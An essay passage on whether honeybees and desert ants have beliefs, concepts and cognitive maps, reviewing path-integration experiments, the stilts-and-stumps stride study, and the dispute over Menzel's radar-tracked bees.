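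Tetzlaff argued in 2006 that distributed neural networks cannot explain systematicity, because their representations have no parts that are themselves representations. Work on the central complex gives a reason to doubt this. In many models, a single wave of activity across a row of cells encodes a whole vector. The position of the wave's peak gives the direction, and its height gives the distance. Any direction can be combined with any distance, even though neither has a separate symbol. A bee's thoughts about vectors could therefore be fully systematic without being structured like sentences.

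Someone might go further and try to explain systematicity without representations. Verdejo (2015), in *The systematicity challenge to anti-representational dynamicism*, responds by first describing systematicity purely in terms of behaviour, with honeybee communication as his example. This lets a sceptic accept that bees are systematic before deciding what is going on inside them. He then argues that theories without representations either fail to explain systematicity or turn out to describe how a representational system is built.

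A map is another alternative to sentences. One can put a marker for nectar or pollen anywhere on a map, and moving the marker changes what the map represents. Camp argues that maps and diagrams can also be compositional, so an animal whose thoughts have parts need not think in a language. She made the point about baboons, but it applies to bees too. Arango Muñoz concludes that we cannot infer the format of a thought from its content, because several formats can carry the same content.

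The format of a bee's thoughts affects which combinations are easy. A map that shows both nectar and pollen also shows where they are relative to each other, whereas a bee with a list of vectors from the hive has to work this out. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (Menzel, 2023) describes the bee's memory of the landscape as a metric layout tied to a sun compass, which suggests a map. But a simple map can't easily show that water is either to the west or to the south, or that if it rains the stream will fill. A bee that thought only in maps would freely recombine thoughts about where things are, but hardly any other thoughts.

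Some reasoning that looks logical may need only a map. In an ancient story, a dog tracking an animal reaches a three-way fork, sniffs two of the paths, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to reason by elimination. In the same volume, Michael Rescorla proposes that it could instead assign probabilities to places on a map, so that finding no scent on two paths raises the probability of the third. Arango Muñoz thinks Rescorla shows this account to be coherent and useful but not better than a language of thought. The same two explanations would be available for a bee that found two of her usual patches empty and flew directly to another.

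### Aguilera's two objections

Aguilera Dreyse has two objections to crediting bees with concepts. The first is that a bee has no single concept of the hive. Whether this is right depends on how we count concepts. A person may think of the same stuff as water or as H2O. These concepts have the same content, but they are expressed by different symbols and lead to different thoughts, one about drinking and the other about chemistry. A bee's indoor and outdoor representations of the hive differ in the same two ways. Carruthers is willing to credit the bee with several languages of thought, one for each module. Aguilera Dreyse replies that something must keep the different uses coherent before we can credit the bee with a concept of the hive. He suggests that language may do this in people.

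His second objection concerns Evans's constraint. Suppose a bee has one module that recognises flowers and another that steers it outdoors. The bee can think with the first that the flower is yellow and with the second that the hive is yellow, but Evans's constraint requires it to use the same ability in both thoughts. It does not do this if each module has its own concept of yellow. The bee still satisfies Carruthers's weak version of the constraint, and Aguilera Dreyse thinks this makes that version too weak. A module with a few built-in combinations would satisfy it even if the module's concepts could never be used outside their fixed roles.

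The complaint about the weak version is fair, but it succeeds only if the combinations themselves are fixed, and in bees the combinations of things and places are not. Built-in rules are not a problem if the things they operate on can vary. A pocket calculator adds by a fixed rule, but it can add any two numbers. The bee's rule for turning a remembered vector into a flight may be equally fixed, but the places she remembers depend on what she has found.

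The rest of the argument depends on how isolated the bee's modules are from one another. Aguilera Dreyse's colour example is, as he says, fictional. Real bees can learn the colour of their own hive front as well as the colours of flowers, and bees that learn to choose a matching colour can go on to choose a matching smell, which would be surprising if each task had its own isolated store of information. One could train bees to a colour at the hive entrance and test whether they then prefer it among flowers. A strong preference would be evidence that bees use the same representation of the colour in both settings.

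*On Being Simple Minded* also says that any goal can combine with any piece of information, which is hard to reconcile with sealed modules. Someone who thinks that bees have beliefs can keep the claim about free combination and give up strict modularity. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) raises a similar objection to Carruthers's model and to one by the anthropologist Dan Sperber, concluding that minds made entirely of modules cannot satisfy the generality constraint. Both are models of the human mind, so the objection would count against people too if people had such minds. It is therefore more an objection to the models than to the view that bees have beliefs.

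### How much recombination belief requires

Quilty-Dunn denies that having a concept requires any ability to recombine it. On his view, concepts are symbols stored in memory, and recombining them also takes working memory and a suitable mental architecture. He imagines a thinker who has a very long concept, that of a horse smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth, but whose memory fails whenever she tries to build a thought with it. If a chip that added memory would let her use the concept, then she already had it and lacked only the memory to use it.

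This could explain why a bee fails to make many combinations even if she has the concepts, since her memory may be small. But the same defence would also cover concepts she could never use. Quilty-Dunn allows that a creature might store a symbol that it can never retrieve, and such a symbol would not help explain why a bee flies north. Beliefs have to guide action, so a bee's concepts must at least be able to enter the thoughts that she acts on. Recombination is then the main evidence that her thoughts have conceptual parts, even if having those parts doesn't consist in being able to recombine them.

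Bees clearly meet Carruthers's weak version. They probably also meet a middle version, which requires many combinations within one domain, if that domain is the things bees collect or live in and where those things are relative to home. It is unclear whether individual bees form combinations across the whole domain, and whether they can think about where things are without relating them to the hive. Nothing suggests that bees meet the strong version. For example, that would require a bee to combine what she knows about odours inside the hive with what she knows about distant landmarks in every way that her concepts allow.

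On Evans's view, this would mean that bees have no thoughts. If beliefs are instead states that carry information and combine with goals to select actions, it would mean only that bees have few beliefs, covering a narrow range. If a bee cannot think that a landmark smells of wax, she lacks a thought that none of her goals requires. The case for bee beliefs would be much weaker if bees that could find nectar in any direction could not learn to find pollen in the same places. That would suggest that "nectar to the north" was a single unit, and explaining a bee's flight would no longer require a belief with parts.

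Passing the recombination test does not establish belief either. A GPS unit has no desires, yet it recombines perfectly within its domain, because its owner can attach any label to any position.

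## How desert ants keep track of the way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* keep track of the distance and direction to their nest. Most experiments have used *Cataglyphis fortis*, which lives on the Tunisian salt pans and scavenges insects that have died in the heat. One trip can cover more than a kilometre and last over an hour, according to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*. The ground has almost no landmarks, and the heat makes scent trails useless, as *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* explains. An ant follows a winding path until she finds food, then runs almost straight back to the nest entrance, a small hole in the ground.

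### The running sum

Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east from her nest and then 40 metres north. She is now 50 metres from the nest, and home lies about 37 degrees west of south. This distance and direction make up her home vector, which she updates as she walks. Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996) stress in *Visual navigation in insects* that she does not store the shape of her outward path and then work out the way home at the end.

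One way to do this is to keep two totals, one for movement east and one for movement north. A step of length s, at an angle φ measured anticlockwise from east, adds s cos φ to the east total and s sin φ to the north total. The ant could instead keep track of her distance r and direction ν from the nest. *Egocentric Path Integration Models and their Application to Desert Arthropods* (Merkle, Rost and Alt, 2018) gives the rule for updating these: a short step changes the distance by s cos(φ − ν) and the direction by (s/r) sin(φ − ν). When the ant in the example turns north, she is 30 metres from the nest and walking at right angles to the line from it, so her next metre adds almost nothing to the distance and changes the direction by about two degrees. Both methods give the same answer if the ant does them exactly, so accurate homing can't show which one she uses.

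A desert ant needs to measure direction and distance as she travels. For direction she relies mainly on the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which depends on the sun's position. Wehner and colleagues report that ants and bees compare the sky with a fixed inner template that is simpler than the real pattern. An ant that sees the same patch of sky on the way out and the way back makes no error, but one that sees the whole sky on one journey and only a patch on the other goes off course. Ants can also use the sun itself, the wind and the earth's magnetic field.

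How ants measure distance was harder to explain. Ants that carried up to four times their own weight still ran the right distance, so they don't judge distance by effort. When experimenters moved a pattern under a transparent floor, ants misjudged how far they had gone, which suggests that they use the apparent movement of the ground. But they still judge distance well on a featureless floor, or with the lower halves of their eyes covered, so they must also use something else.

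### Ants in the wrong place

If someone picks up the ant in the example after she finds food and carries her 100 metres east, her home vector doesn't change. She runs 50 metres in the old direction and starts searching 100 metres east of her nest.

Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999), in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, took 21 ants from a feeder at the end of a 15-metre channel and released them on open ground elsewhere. The ants ran parallel to the channel, as if they had not been moved, and on average stopped to search after about 11 metres. Species differ in how far they follow this home vector, their stored estimate of the direction and distance to the nest, when the surroundings look wrong. Cheung, Hiby and Narendra (2012), in *Ant Navigation*, report that some run 90 per cent of the vector's length and others only 50 centimetres.

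A control rules out the possibility that the displaced ants were only following a habit of running a certain way when carrying food. Ants that have already run home have used up their vector. When experimenters move them to unfamiliar ground, the ants search around the release point, with no bias towards the direction they had been running.

*Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes ants that experimenters carried from the feeder to their own nest entrance. The ants ignored the smell of the nest, the small landmarks around it and their nestmates running in and out. They ran away from the nest, in the direction that would have led home from the feeder. The home vector resets to zero only when an ant enters the nest.

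### Errors on bent routes

In *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, Müller and Wehner (1988) made ants walk to food along channels with a bend, then released them on open ground. An ant that summed her movements exactly would have headed straight for where the nest should be. The ants missed by an amount that depended on the angle of the bend and the relative lengths of the channel's two sections.

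Suppose the ant walks ten metres east and then five metres north. Home is about 27 degrees south of west. She heads further south than that and crosses the first leg of her route before she gets as far as the nest. Wehner and colleagues think the error may be useful because it makes her more likely to come across a route she knows.

Müller and Wehner concluded that ants use a simple approximation to the true sum. As Merkle and colleagues describe it, this approximation replaces the sine and cosine with straight lines and simple curves. The simplest replacement for the cosine is a line that falls evenly from 1, when the ant walks directly away from the nest, to −1, when she walks directly towards it. A metre walked at 45 degrees to the line from the nest then counts as half a metre of extra distance, when it really adds about 0.71 metres. Steps directly away from the nest or towards it are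 counted correctly, so a straight trip produces no error. On ordinary foraging trips, the ants' turns make the errors cancel.

The rule fits the ants' errors well, but other mechanisms might fit them too. Wehner and colleagues warn against mistaking a rule that describes an animal's behavior for the mechanism that produces it. A simulated network of nerve cells can produce either the ants' errors or the exact answer, depending on small changes to its settings. In other simulations, the network adds up the legs of the trip exactly, but its memory slowly fades. The first leg, being the oldest, has faded most by the time the simulated ant turns for home, so the ant behaves as if that leg had been shorter and misses on the same side as real ants do.

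### Stilts and stumps

The idea that ants measure distance by their steps dates from 1904, and in 2006 biologists published a direct test of it. They trained ants to walk ten metres along a channel to a feeder. They caught each ant there and either glued pig bristles to her legs as stilts or cut her legs off mid-shin. Then they gave her food, let her run home in a longer channel, and noted where she turned round to search. Later they returned the ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their altered legs.

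| Legs | Average stride | Distance run when the legs changed at the feeder | Distance run when the legs were the same both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.0 mm | not applicable | 10.20 m |
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants fitted with stilts after the outward trip ran 50% too far on the way home, and ants whose legs were shortened to stumps at that point stopped little more than halfway. Both groups ran the right distance once they had also made the outward trip on their altered legs. These results are as expected if an ant takes about as many strides home as she took on the way out.

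The sizes of the errors fit this explanation less well. If the ants took the same number of strides each way, those on stumps should have run about 6.7 metres, which is fairly close to what they did. Those on stilts should have run only about 11.6 metres, but they ran 15.3. The experimenters came close to that figure only by assuming that the ants had walked faster, and so taken longer strides, than the measurements showed. The result is strong evidence that strides matter, but weaker evidence that they are the only factor.

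A step count alone would also fail on hilly ground, because crossing hills takes more steps than covering the same horizontal distance on the flat. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that the home vector stays accurate even when part of the journey crosses a series of hills, so the ants must somehow allow for the slope.

### One vector for two journeys

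There is better evidence in ants than in bees that a single memory serves both the way out and the way home. Collett and colleagues trained ants to reach a feeder along a channel that ran north-east. They then carried the ants a short way south to the start of a second channel, which led north-west to the nest. After several days of training, the researchers let the ants run on open ground.

The ants ran roughly west from the feeder, between the direction their path integration would have given and the direction of the return channel. They also now ran roughly east when leaving the nest, the opposite of their new way home. This was surprising because the outward channel had always led them straight to food, so they had no reason to change what they had learned about the way out. Collett and colleagues conclude that the ant stores one vector and uses it in both directions. They leave open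 whether training had altered the stored vector or the process that compares it with the ant's current position.

In one model, the ant stores her running total at the feeder, resets it to zero, and turns her compass round by 180 degrees. Some ants ran away from their own nest entrance, which is evidence against the reset. Voegeli and colleagues prefer an account in which the total keeps running throughout the trip and a copy of the home vector goes into long-term memory. Hours or even days later, the ant can recall this vector in reverse to reach the food again, walking until her running total matches the recalled vector.

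Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest and 45 degrees apart. They then removed the food from the first feeder and opened a new channel there, lined up with the second feeder 4.1 metres away. The walls hid everything but the sky. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on the side where the second feeder had been, and their search gradually spread towards it. Ants that knew only the first feeder showed no preference, with eight turning first on the left and nine on the right.

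The narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day, so the researchers could work out where each ant should have judged the second feeder to be. The ants searched where their own measurements put the food. They went too far along when the distortion should have made the gap between the feeders seem too long, and stopped too near when it should have made the gap seem too short.

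An ant could do this by recalling the vector of the second feeder and moving until her running total matches it, without working out the line from one feeder to the other. Patel and colleagues found that bumblebees also keep several such vectors in memory.

### Cells that could hold the vector

Biologists have recorded cells in the fruit fly's central complex that respond to the fly's heading. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (Jeffery, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a fly walks on a ball floating on air and its steps control a display in front of it. As the fly turns, a patch of activity moves round a ring of cells, following a landmark on the display. The patch also follows the fly's turns in the dark, so the cells must combine what the fly sees with how it moves.

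In 2017, Stone and colleagues published a model of how the central complex might turn heading into a home vector. It draws on the brain of the bee *Megalopta*. Each cell in an array stands for one direction and keeps a running total, which rises when the insect moves the opposite way and falls when it moves in that direction. After the insect has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, the cell for west holds 30, the cell for south 40 and the cell for south-west about 49, while the cells for east and north hold −30 and −40. A real cell can't fire at a negative rate, so it would hold these totals as amounts above or below a resting level. Across the array, the totals form a wave that peaks in the direction of home.

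To steer, the model shifts the stored wave slightly to the left and to the right, and compares each version with the pattern for the insect's current heading. The insect turns towards the side that matches better, and goes straight when the two match equally well. The model therefore doesn't need to calculate an angle separately or use any trigonometry beyond the shape of the wave.

Such an array can be small. In simulations from *A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents*, homing errors fell sharply as the number of cells in each layer rose from six to eighteen, but hardly fell after that. The ring of heading cells has 16 to 32 columns.

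Later recordings support part of the model. When wind pushes a fly sideways, the fly travels in a different direction from the one it faces, so an insect that summed its headings would get lost. In 2022 Lyu, Abbott and Maimon reported a signal in the fly's central complex for the direction of travel, which the circuit computes by adding vectors. Lu and colleagues published related work on how the fly converts movement relative to its body into movement relative to the world. These signals represent the fly's current movement, so they are the right inputs for a running sum but not the sum itself. The direct test of the model would be to record the wave growing as an insect walks away from its nest, or to alter the wave and see whether the insect runs to the wrong place.

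### Does the ant represent where her nest is?

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel, who wrote about path integration in *The Organization of Learning* (1990), says that a desert ant represents its position relative to its nest. Something in the ant's brain corresponds to the nest's distance and direction, and the brain uses it in computations that guide the ant home. On this view, an ant and a ship's navigator represent their positions in the same basic sense, though only the navigator could explain what she is doing.

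The philosopher Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), holds that ant path integration can be explained without representation. The ant's internal states carry information about distance and direction, but tree rings also carry information about a tree's age, and nobody concludes that the tree represents its age. Burge reserves the word "representation" for states that we need to call accurate or inaccurate to explain what an animal does.

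We might explain the ant's run home without these terms as follows. Each stride and each glimpse of the sky changes a state in her brain. When she picks up food, this state drives her legs until it returns to zero. Natural selection has kept this mechanism because it usually brings ants home. When an experimenter carries her 100 metres east, the mechanism works as usual and the result is bad for her, but the explanation doesn't require us to say that she was wrong about anything.

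The ants that ran away from their own nest fit this explanation well. If a woman walked past her front door because she still had a hundred paces to go, we would hesitate to say she had a belief about where the door was. The ants' home vector likewise looks more like an instruction to run a certain distance than a report of where the nest is.

Ants use the vector for more than running home. They can recall it in reverse days later, or switch from one feeder's vector to another's. Buehlmann, Hansson and Knaden, in *Flexible weighing of olfactory and vector information in the desert ant*, found that homing ants respond to nest odour only when the vector indicates that they are close to their own nest, which keeps them out of foreign nests. Ants also search more widely after longer trips, when the vector is less reliable, and *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies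 in desert ants* treats the width of the search as a measure of the ant's confidence.

The simplest description of what these effects have in common is that the vector stands for where the ant is relative to her nest, though we could also describe each effect as a separate causal link. Bennett's rule is to attribute content when it unifies effects in this way, so it favours Gallistel. The way ants correct for hills also supports him, because their measure tracks ground distance and not the movements of their legs. Burge himself treats this sort of constancy, where a state tracks something in the world while sensory signals vary, as a mark of genuine perception.

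Burge could answer that one quantity often has several effects without representing anything. For example, a car's engine temperature may control a fan, a warning light and the fuel supply. This is a fair reply, but whether it succeeds depends on how strictly we define representation. If a representation is just an internal state that stands for something and can be inaccurate, the home vector is one, and so is the reading from the car's temperature sensor. Neither is a belief, because a belief must also work together with a desire.

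### The ant and the five tests

Path integration easily passes the detachment test, since the ant can't see or smell her nest for most of the journey. It also does well on the error test, provided we accept that the vector represents something. Displaced ants and ants newly fitted with stilts act on a false value of the vector, and we can predict their behavior from that value.

There is good evidence that an ant uses the same vector, or its reverse, to get home, to return to the food and to judge when a smell is worth following. All of these uses concern getting to a place, however, so a sceptic could count them as parts of one foraging routine.

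The results on recombination are mixed. As in bees, a vector can combine any direction with any distance, and an ant that remembers vectors to two feeders can walk from one to the other by a route she has never taken. But every vector starts at the nest, and Voegeli and colleagues found no sign that ants attach vectors to views of any other place. They mention negative results from unpublished preliminary tests of whether an ant placed at a familiar feeder can head straight for another.

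The test of whether an ant's wants are separate from her information about where things are has the least evidence. An ant follows a vector outwards when she leaves the nest and follows it home when she has food, so how she uses it depends on her state. Collett and colleagues also note that foragers disturbed by experimenters tend to stop looking for food and go home, though they have learned nothing new about where anything is. Both could be fixed responses, one to carrying food and the other to alarm. Voegeli and colleagues suggest that an ant weights each food vector by such things as the distance and quality of the food and the time since her last visit. If so, experimenters could train ants to find sugar at one feeder and protein at another, feed the colony one of the two until it had plenty, and see which vector the ants followed when they next came out.

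## Maps or remembered views in bees and ants

A home vector relates an ant only to her nest, but someone who knows a town can walk from the library to the station even if she has only ever gone to each from home. If she is dropped at the swimming pool, she can work out the way to either. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman described rats as having this kind of memory, which he called a cognitive map.

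### What a map would add

According to Jeffery and colleagues, most researchers agree that a cognitive map must at least place several locations in one coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two points. If a bee has such a map of her hive and two food sites, adding a pond to it fixes the pond's position relative to all three.

An insect might have something less than a full map. A vector map consists of several fixed points with vectors attached to them, but no common frame of reference. A cognitive graph consists of links between places, with some distances and directions that need not be consistent overall. Similarly, a commuter may know every leg of her journey and still put her office in the wrong place when she draws a map.

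Most researchers accept that mammals have cognitive maps, partly because some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in particular places. Bees have no hippocampus, and researchers have argued for decades about whether insects have maps, as Dhein (2023) explains in *The cognitive map debate in insects*. Supporters have mostly studied honeybees, in the field and in laboratory learning experiments. Opponents have mostly studied ants, and build computer models to find out how much simple mechanisms can explain.

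### Getting home by familiar views

Ants and bees also remember what the scenery looks like. Suppose an ant stores the view she sees while facing her nest from a spot nearby. When she comes that way again, she can turn on the spot, compare what she sees at each angle with the stored view, and walk in the direction that matches best. Distant trees look much the same from a few metres to either side, so the stored view also gives roughly the right direction from nearby places.

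One way to measure the match is to compare two panoramas pixel by pixel. If the stored view has brightness aᵢ at pixel i, and the current view has brightness bᵢ(θ) when the ant has turned through an angle θ, the difference over N pixels is

d(θ) = √[ (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ(θ))² ]

The ant should walk in the direction that makes d smallest. She needs neither a compass nor the distance to the nest. Ants do take directions from the skyline. Jeffery and colleagues describe an experiment in which ants starting their journey home used an artificial skyline that mimicked the real one.

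An ant may not even need to store separate pictures. In computer models of the mushroom body, each view activates a small, distinctive set of cells. When the ant learns a view, the connections from those cells to an output cell weaken, so a familiar view later produces a weaker output than an unfamiliar one. The ant looks from side to side as she walks and follows the heading that gives the weakest output. She can learn the views while her home vector is leading her back to the nest, and later follow the same route without the vector. This memory lets her judge how familiar the present view is, but it doesn't record where she saw the earlier views or in what order. A person can similarly follow a woodland path by going wherever things look familiar, without knowing the direction of the car park.

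*The internal maps of insects* describes a "base model" that combines path integration with remembered vectors and remembered views. In this model the insect uses no knowledge of how places relate to one another and does not associate particular views with particular vectors. The model accounts for most insect navigation, but not all of the evidence.

### Gould's shortcuts and Menzel's radar

In 1986 James Gould claimed that honeybees have maps. He caught foragers as they left the hive for a feeder they knew, released them somewhere else, and reported that they flew straight towards the feeder. Other researchers mostly found that displaced bees set off in the compass direction that would have taken them from the hive to the feeder, as a bee with no map would. Fred Dyer concluded in 1991 that bees in a familiar landscape learn routes rather than maps. Gould's bees could have headed for the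 feeder without a map if they could see, from the release site, landmarks that they usually passed on their way there.

In these experiments, an observer could follow a bee by eye for only a few tens of metres, and recorded the direction in which she vanished. Harmonic radar made it possible to track bees much farther. A tiny antenna on the bee's back returns the radar signal at twice its original frequency, so the receiver can pick her out from the surroundings up to about a kilometre away.

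In work published in 2005, Menzel and his team trained bees to fly to a feeder, carried them in a dark box to another part of the area they had explored, and tracked them after release. The bees first kept to their old course, then searched. Earlier observers saw no sign of a map because they lost sight of the bees during the first part of the flight. After searching, about two thirds of the bees flew straight to the hive. The other third flew to the feeder and then home along the trained route. According to *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, these straight flights covered several hundred metres, and the bees began them at places from which they could see neither the hive nor the feeder.

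Menzel argues that the bees could not have been matching views. The skyline varied by less than two degrees, about the limit of what a bee's eye can resolve, and the flights were fast and straight. But the bees could still see the ground. In a later experiment, bees that had learned to fly along a gravel road sometimes, after release, followed other tracks parallel to it, so features on the ground did guide them.

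The flights by way of the feeder are also open to another interpretation. Only a tenth of these bees landed there, and none searched there, so they may have been heading for the start of a familiar route home rather than for the feeder itself.

### Shortcuts without a map

Cruse and Wehner built their network, which stores vector and landmark memories separately, to show that map-like behaviour does not require a map. The network produces shortcuts through path integration. The simulated insect, like an ant going from one feeder to another, recalls the vector to the second place and moves until its running total matches that vector, without representing how the two places are related.

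This method fails if someone carries a bee away in a box, because her running total does not include the move. She then needs landmarks to get home, and the network's advocates propose that she stores a home vector with each landmark she knows.

Suppose a bee remembers that home is 300 metres west of a certain oak, and 200 metres west and 200 metres north of a certain pine. If she is lost somewhere between the two trees, she can average the two vectors and fly 250 metres west and 100 metres north. This is exactly right from the midpoint between the trees and roughly right from nearby. Displaced bees could therefore fly home from many different places without having a map.

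Another of Menzel's experiments makes it harder to argue that bees have no map. The bees knew one site from their own flights and a second from following a dance. Both sites were the same distance from the hive, either 300 or 650 metres, and their directions from the hive differed by either 30 or 60 degrees. The direct flight between the sites was about half as long as the flight home at 30 degrees, and the same length at 60 degrees. When the sites were 30 degrees apart, bees flew directly from one to the other. When they were 60 degrees apart, bees did this if the sites were 300 metres from the hive, but went home if they were 650 metres away.

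Adding vectors could produce these shortcuts, as Menzel acknowledges. But the bee would have to combine a vector she had flown with one she had only learned from another bee, and also choose between going on and going home. The choice seems to depend on the length of the flight, so the bees have at least vectors they can compare, though they need not have a map.

### Shifting the bees' clocks

Shifting a bee's internal clock turns her sun compass. In *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (2014), Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues, including Gallistel and Menzel, used this to test the idea that bees average home vectors.

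In the example of the oak and the pine, the bee's average vector is about 270 metres long. If her compass is 60 degrees out, she will fly 270 metres in the wrong direction and end up about as far from the hive as when she started. The compass error will not affect a bee that sets her course by features on the ground, as a person does with a street map.

The researchers caught foragers leaving a feeder at nine in the morning and anaesthetised some of them for six hours, which delays the internal clock. They released these bees and a control group in a flat field with almost no skyline. As expected, the two groups set off in directions that differed on average by 62 degrees. But the difference in their compasses seemed to have no effect later, when the bees corrected their course and headed home.

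| | Anaesthetised bees | Control bees |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the hive | 19 of 24 | 11 of 13 |
| Average time after the first part of the flight | 154 seconds | 140 seconds |
| Average distance after the first part of the flight | 1,687 metres | 1,452 metres |

In a second experiment, a line of bushes was visible from the release sites, and bees in both groups flew to or along it. Ten of twelve anaesthetised bees and seven of eight control bees got home.

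With so few bees, the experiment could not have detected a small effect. Cheeseman and colleagues calculated that the numbers of bees reaching home favoured no effect of anaesthesia over an effect of any size, up to total failure, by about 3.5 to 1. The numbers favoured no effect over a reduction of at most 20 percentage points in the proportion getting home by only 1.05 to 1, which is almost no evidence either way. Still, a 60-degree error in every home vector should have caused the bees severe difficulty, and it did not.

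Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, replied that the experiment had tested only one alternative to a map. Insects can also steer without a compass, by comparing what they see with a stored view. They found it odd to assume that the terrain contains enough information for a bee to recognise where she is, but not enough to guide her home without a map. To show that it could guide her, they built a virtual copy of the site and calculated what a bee would see from the feeder and from two of the release points. At all three places, the view best matched the stored one when the bee faced roughly towards the hive.

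Cheung and colleagues also suggested that the anaesthetic might have erased the bees' home vectors rather than shifted their compasses. The clock-shift theory predicted flight in the same direction as the trained feeder, and at least 8 of the 24 anaesthetised bees in the first experiment flew towards the feeder first, as did 7 of the 12 in the second.

Their reconstruction is less damaging to the first experiment than to the second, because they modelled the second experiment's release points, where the bushes were visible, and the main evidence for a map came from the flat site. They do point out that a flying bee also sees the ground, which would give it more information. Menzel answers that there is no evidence that bees can see a skyline in finer detail than their eyes resolve, and that a shifted clock takes days to recover. Neither answer addresses the possibility that bees steered by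 views of the ground, or that the anaesthetic erased the home vector.

Dyer told Scientific American that the results were good evidence against a form of vector addition tied to the sun but did not convince him that bees have a map. This seems right, because the bees got home by using something on the ground, and the experiment doesn't show whether they used it as a map or as a familiar scene.

### Vectors that bees recall at a place

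Researchers cannot be sure what a bee in the wild has seen before, so Patel and colleagues tested bumblebees in a plain round arena 1.5 metres across. They clipped the bees' wings and let them forage there on foot for three days. The feeder was in the centre, and the hive entrance was half a metre from it, below floor level. The bees' only guide to direction was polarised light from an overhead lamp.

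The researchers then turned the light by 90 degrees before the bees came out. A bee relying on path integration should still have found her way home, because she walked out and back under the same light. A bee relying on a memory from training should have run at right angles to the true direction. Experienced foragers mostly ran at right angles at first, but over ten trips they gradually switched to the true direction.

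The bees may have stopped trusting the old memory and gone back to path integration, or they may have stored a new vector. To find out, the researchers waited until each of 13 bees had run in the right direction on two trips in a row, then carried her from the hive entrance to the feeder. Because she had not walked there, path integration could not guide her. The bees still mostly ran along the line between the feeder and the hive, so they must have stored the new vector. They also searched a little where the old vector led, which suggests that they had kept both.

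The evidence is limited because polarised light looks the same when turned by 180 degrees. A bee therefore could not tell the direction of the hive from its opposite, and the researchers could test only whether she ran along the right line. The bees' directions were also widely scattered. Zhang and colleagues challenged the findings, and in *Reply to Zhang et al*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2025) maintained that parallel vector memories are needed to explain all of the bees' behaviour.

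If the finding is right, bumblebees go beyond the base model, because they recall a vector when they recognise a place. Desert ants apparently don't do this at a familiar feeder, so ants and bees may differ. Patel and colleagues propose that bees could build a vector map by storing a home vector at each of several places and adding these vectors together to travel between places. They acknowledge that they did not test the adding, and both of the bumblebees' vectors led from one feeder to one hive. They also report 15 to 20 cells in each half of the bumblebee brain that look suitable for storing vectors. If each cell stores one, a bee could store no more than about 40.

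### Menzel's network and recent work

Menzel thinks vectors leave out the view of the landscape from above, which matters most to a flying insect. In his 2023 account, a bee's memory is a network of places. At each place she stores an aerial picture together with her home vector, the sun's position, the time of day and what she was trying to do. Overlap between the pictures links neighbouring places.

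Some of the evidence for remembered views comes from bees in places they had never seen. Bullinger, Greggers and Menzel (2023), in *Generalization of navigation memory in honeybees*, took foragers from five areas with different landscapes and released them all at one new site. Bees from different areas searched differently, which they should not have done if they were searching at random. The differences partly matched how closely the fields, paths and channels at home resembled those at the new site. So bees use what they know about ground features in new surroundings. This doesn't show that their memories of home form a map, because a bee that remembered only unconnected views could also be drawn to a familiar-looking channel. Menzel himself grants that vectors attached to places would formally be enough to construct a map.

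The vector accounts also have an unresolved problem, because they assume that flying bees combine distance and direction accurately, while most of the good evidence for path integration comes from walking insects. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (*Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, 2025) caught bees on their way to a feeder and made them fly through a two-metre tunnel pointing the wrong way. On leaving the tunnel, the bees turned back towards where the food should have been. After a 45-degree detour, a bee heading for the food's exact position should turn 52 degrees, and one that merely resumes her original direction should turn 45. The average turn was right, but individual bees were often so far off that the researchers could not tell these two possibilities apart from the size of the turn alone.

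Robots give some idea of how little a navigator needs. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (2026) describes a robot that uses path integration on short learning trips to learn the direction and distance home from each view. It can later use the views to find its way home. The paper also includes a new analysis of honeybee flights, which have the winding shape that this kind of learning should produce, though other causes could produce it too.

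### How to tell a map from linked vectors

New shortcuts cannot settle whether bees have maps, because a bee that can add two vectors will take the same shortcut as a bee with a map. *Navigating space and the developing mind* makes the same point about Tolman's rats, whose shortcuts did not strictly prove that they had a map.

A good test for a map would first have to rule out steering by familiar scenery. Experimenters could reconstruct the view from many release sites, as Cheung and colleagues did, and use only the sites where the best match to the bees' remembered views points away from the goal. Bees that flew towards the goal anyway could not be following the match.

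Experimenters could test whether a bee uses a map or linked vectors by teaching her distances that do not fit together. A tunnel with a dense pattern on its walls can make six metres seem to a bee like several hundred. Suppose a bee learned the journeys from the hive to A, from A to B, and from the hive to B, and a patterned tunnel made only the last seem too long. If she had separate vectors, she would look for B in one place when she set out from the hive and in another when she set out from A. If she had a single map, it would give B only one position, so she would look in the same place from both starting points, even if it was wrong.

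Bees would also pass this test if they could add vectors along any chain of places and correct them against one another. But then their vectors would share a frame of reference, and there would be no reason to deny that they had a map.

### Does belief depend on a map?

In Carruthers's example, a bee believes that nectar lies 200 metres north of the hive. This belief concerns only two places, so a single stored vector could encode it. Similarly, a person who can find a bakery only from home still has a belief about where it is.

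Linked vectors do well on several of the five tests. The bumblebees that Patel and colleagues carried to the feeder could not see the hive and had no running total, but a stored vector still guided them, so the vectors pass the detachment test. When the light had been turned, the bees ran the wrong way because they relied on a memory that had been accurate for three days and was now false, so the vectors also pass the error test. There is less evidence of shared use, because the bees used both vectors only to get home. The shortcuts that Menzel's bees took are better evidence of shared use, if the vector that takes a bee from the hive to a feeder also guides her there from another site.

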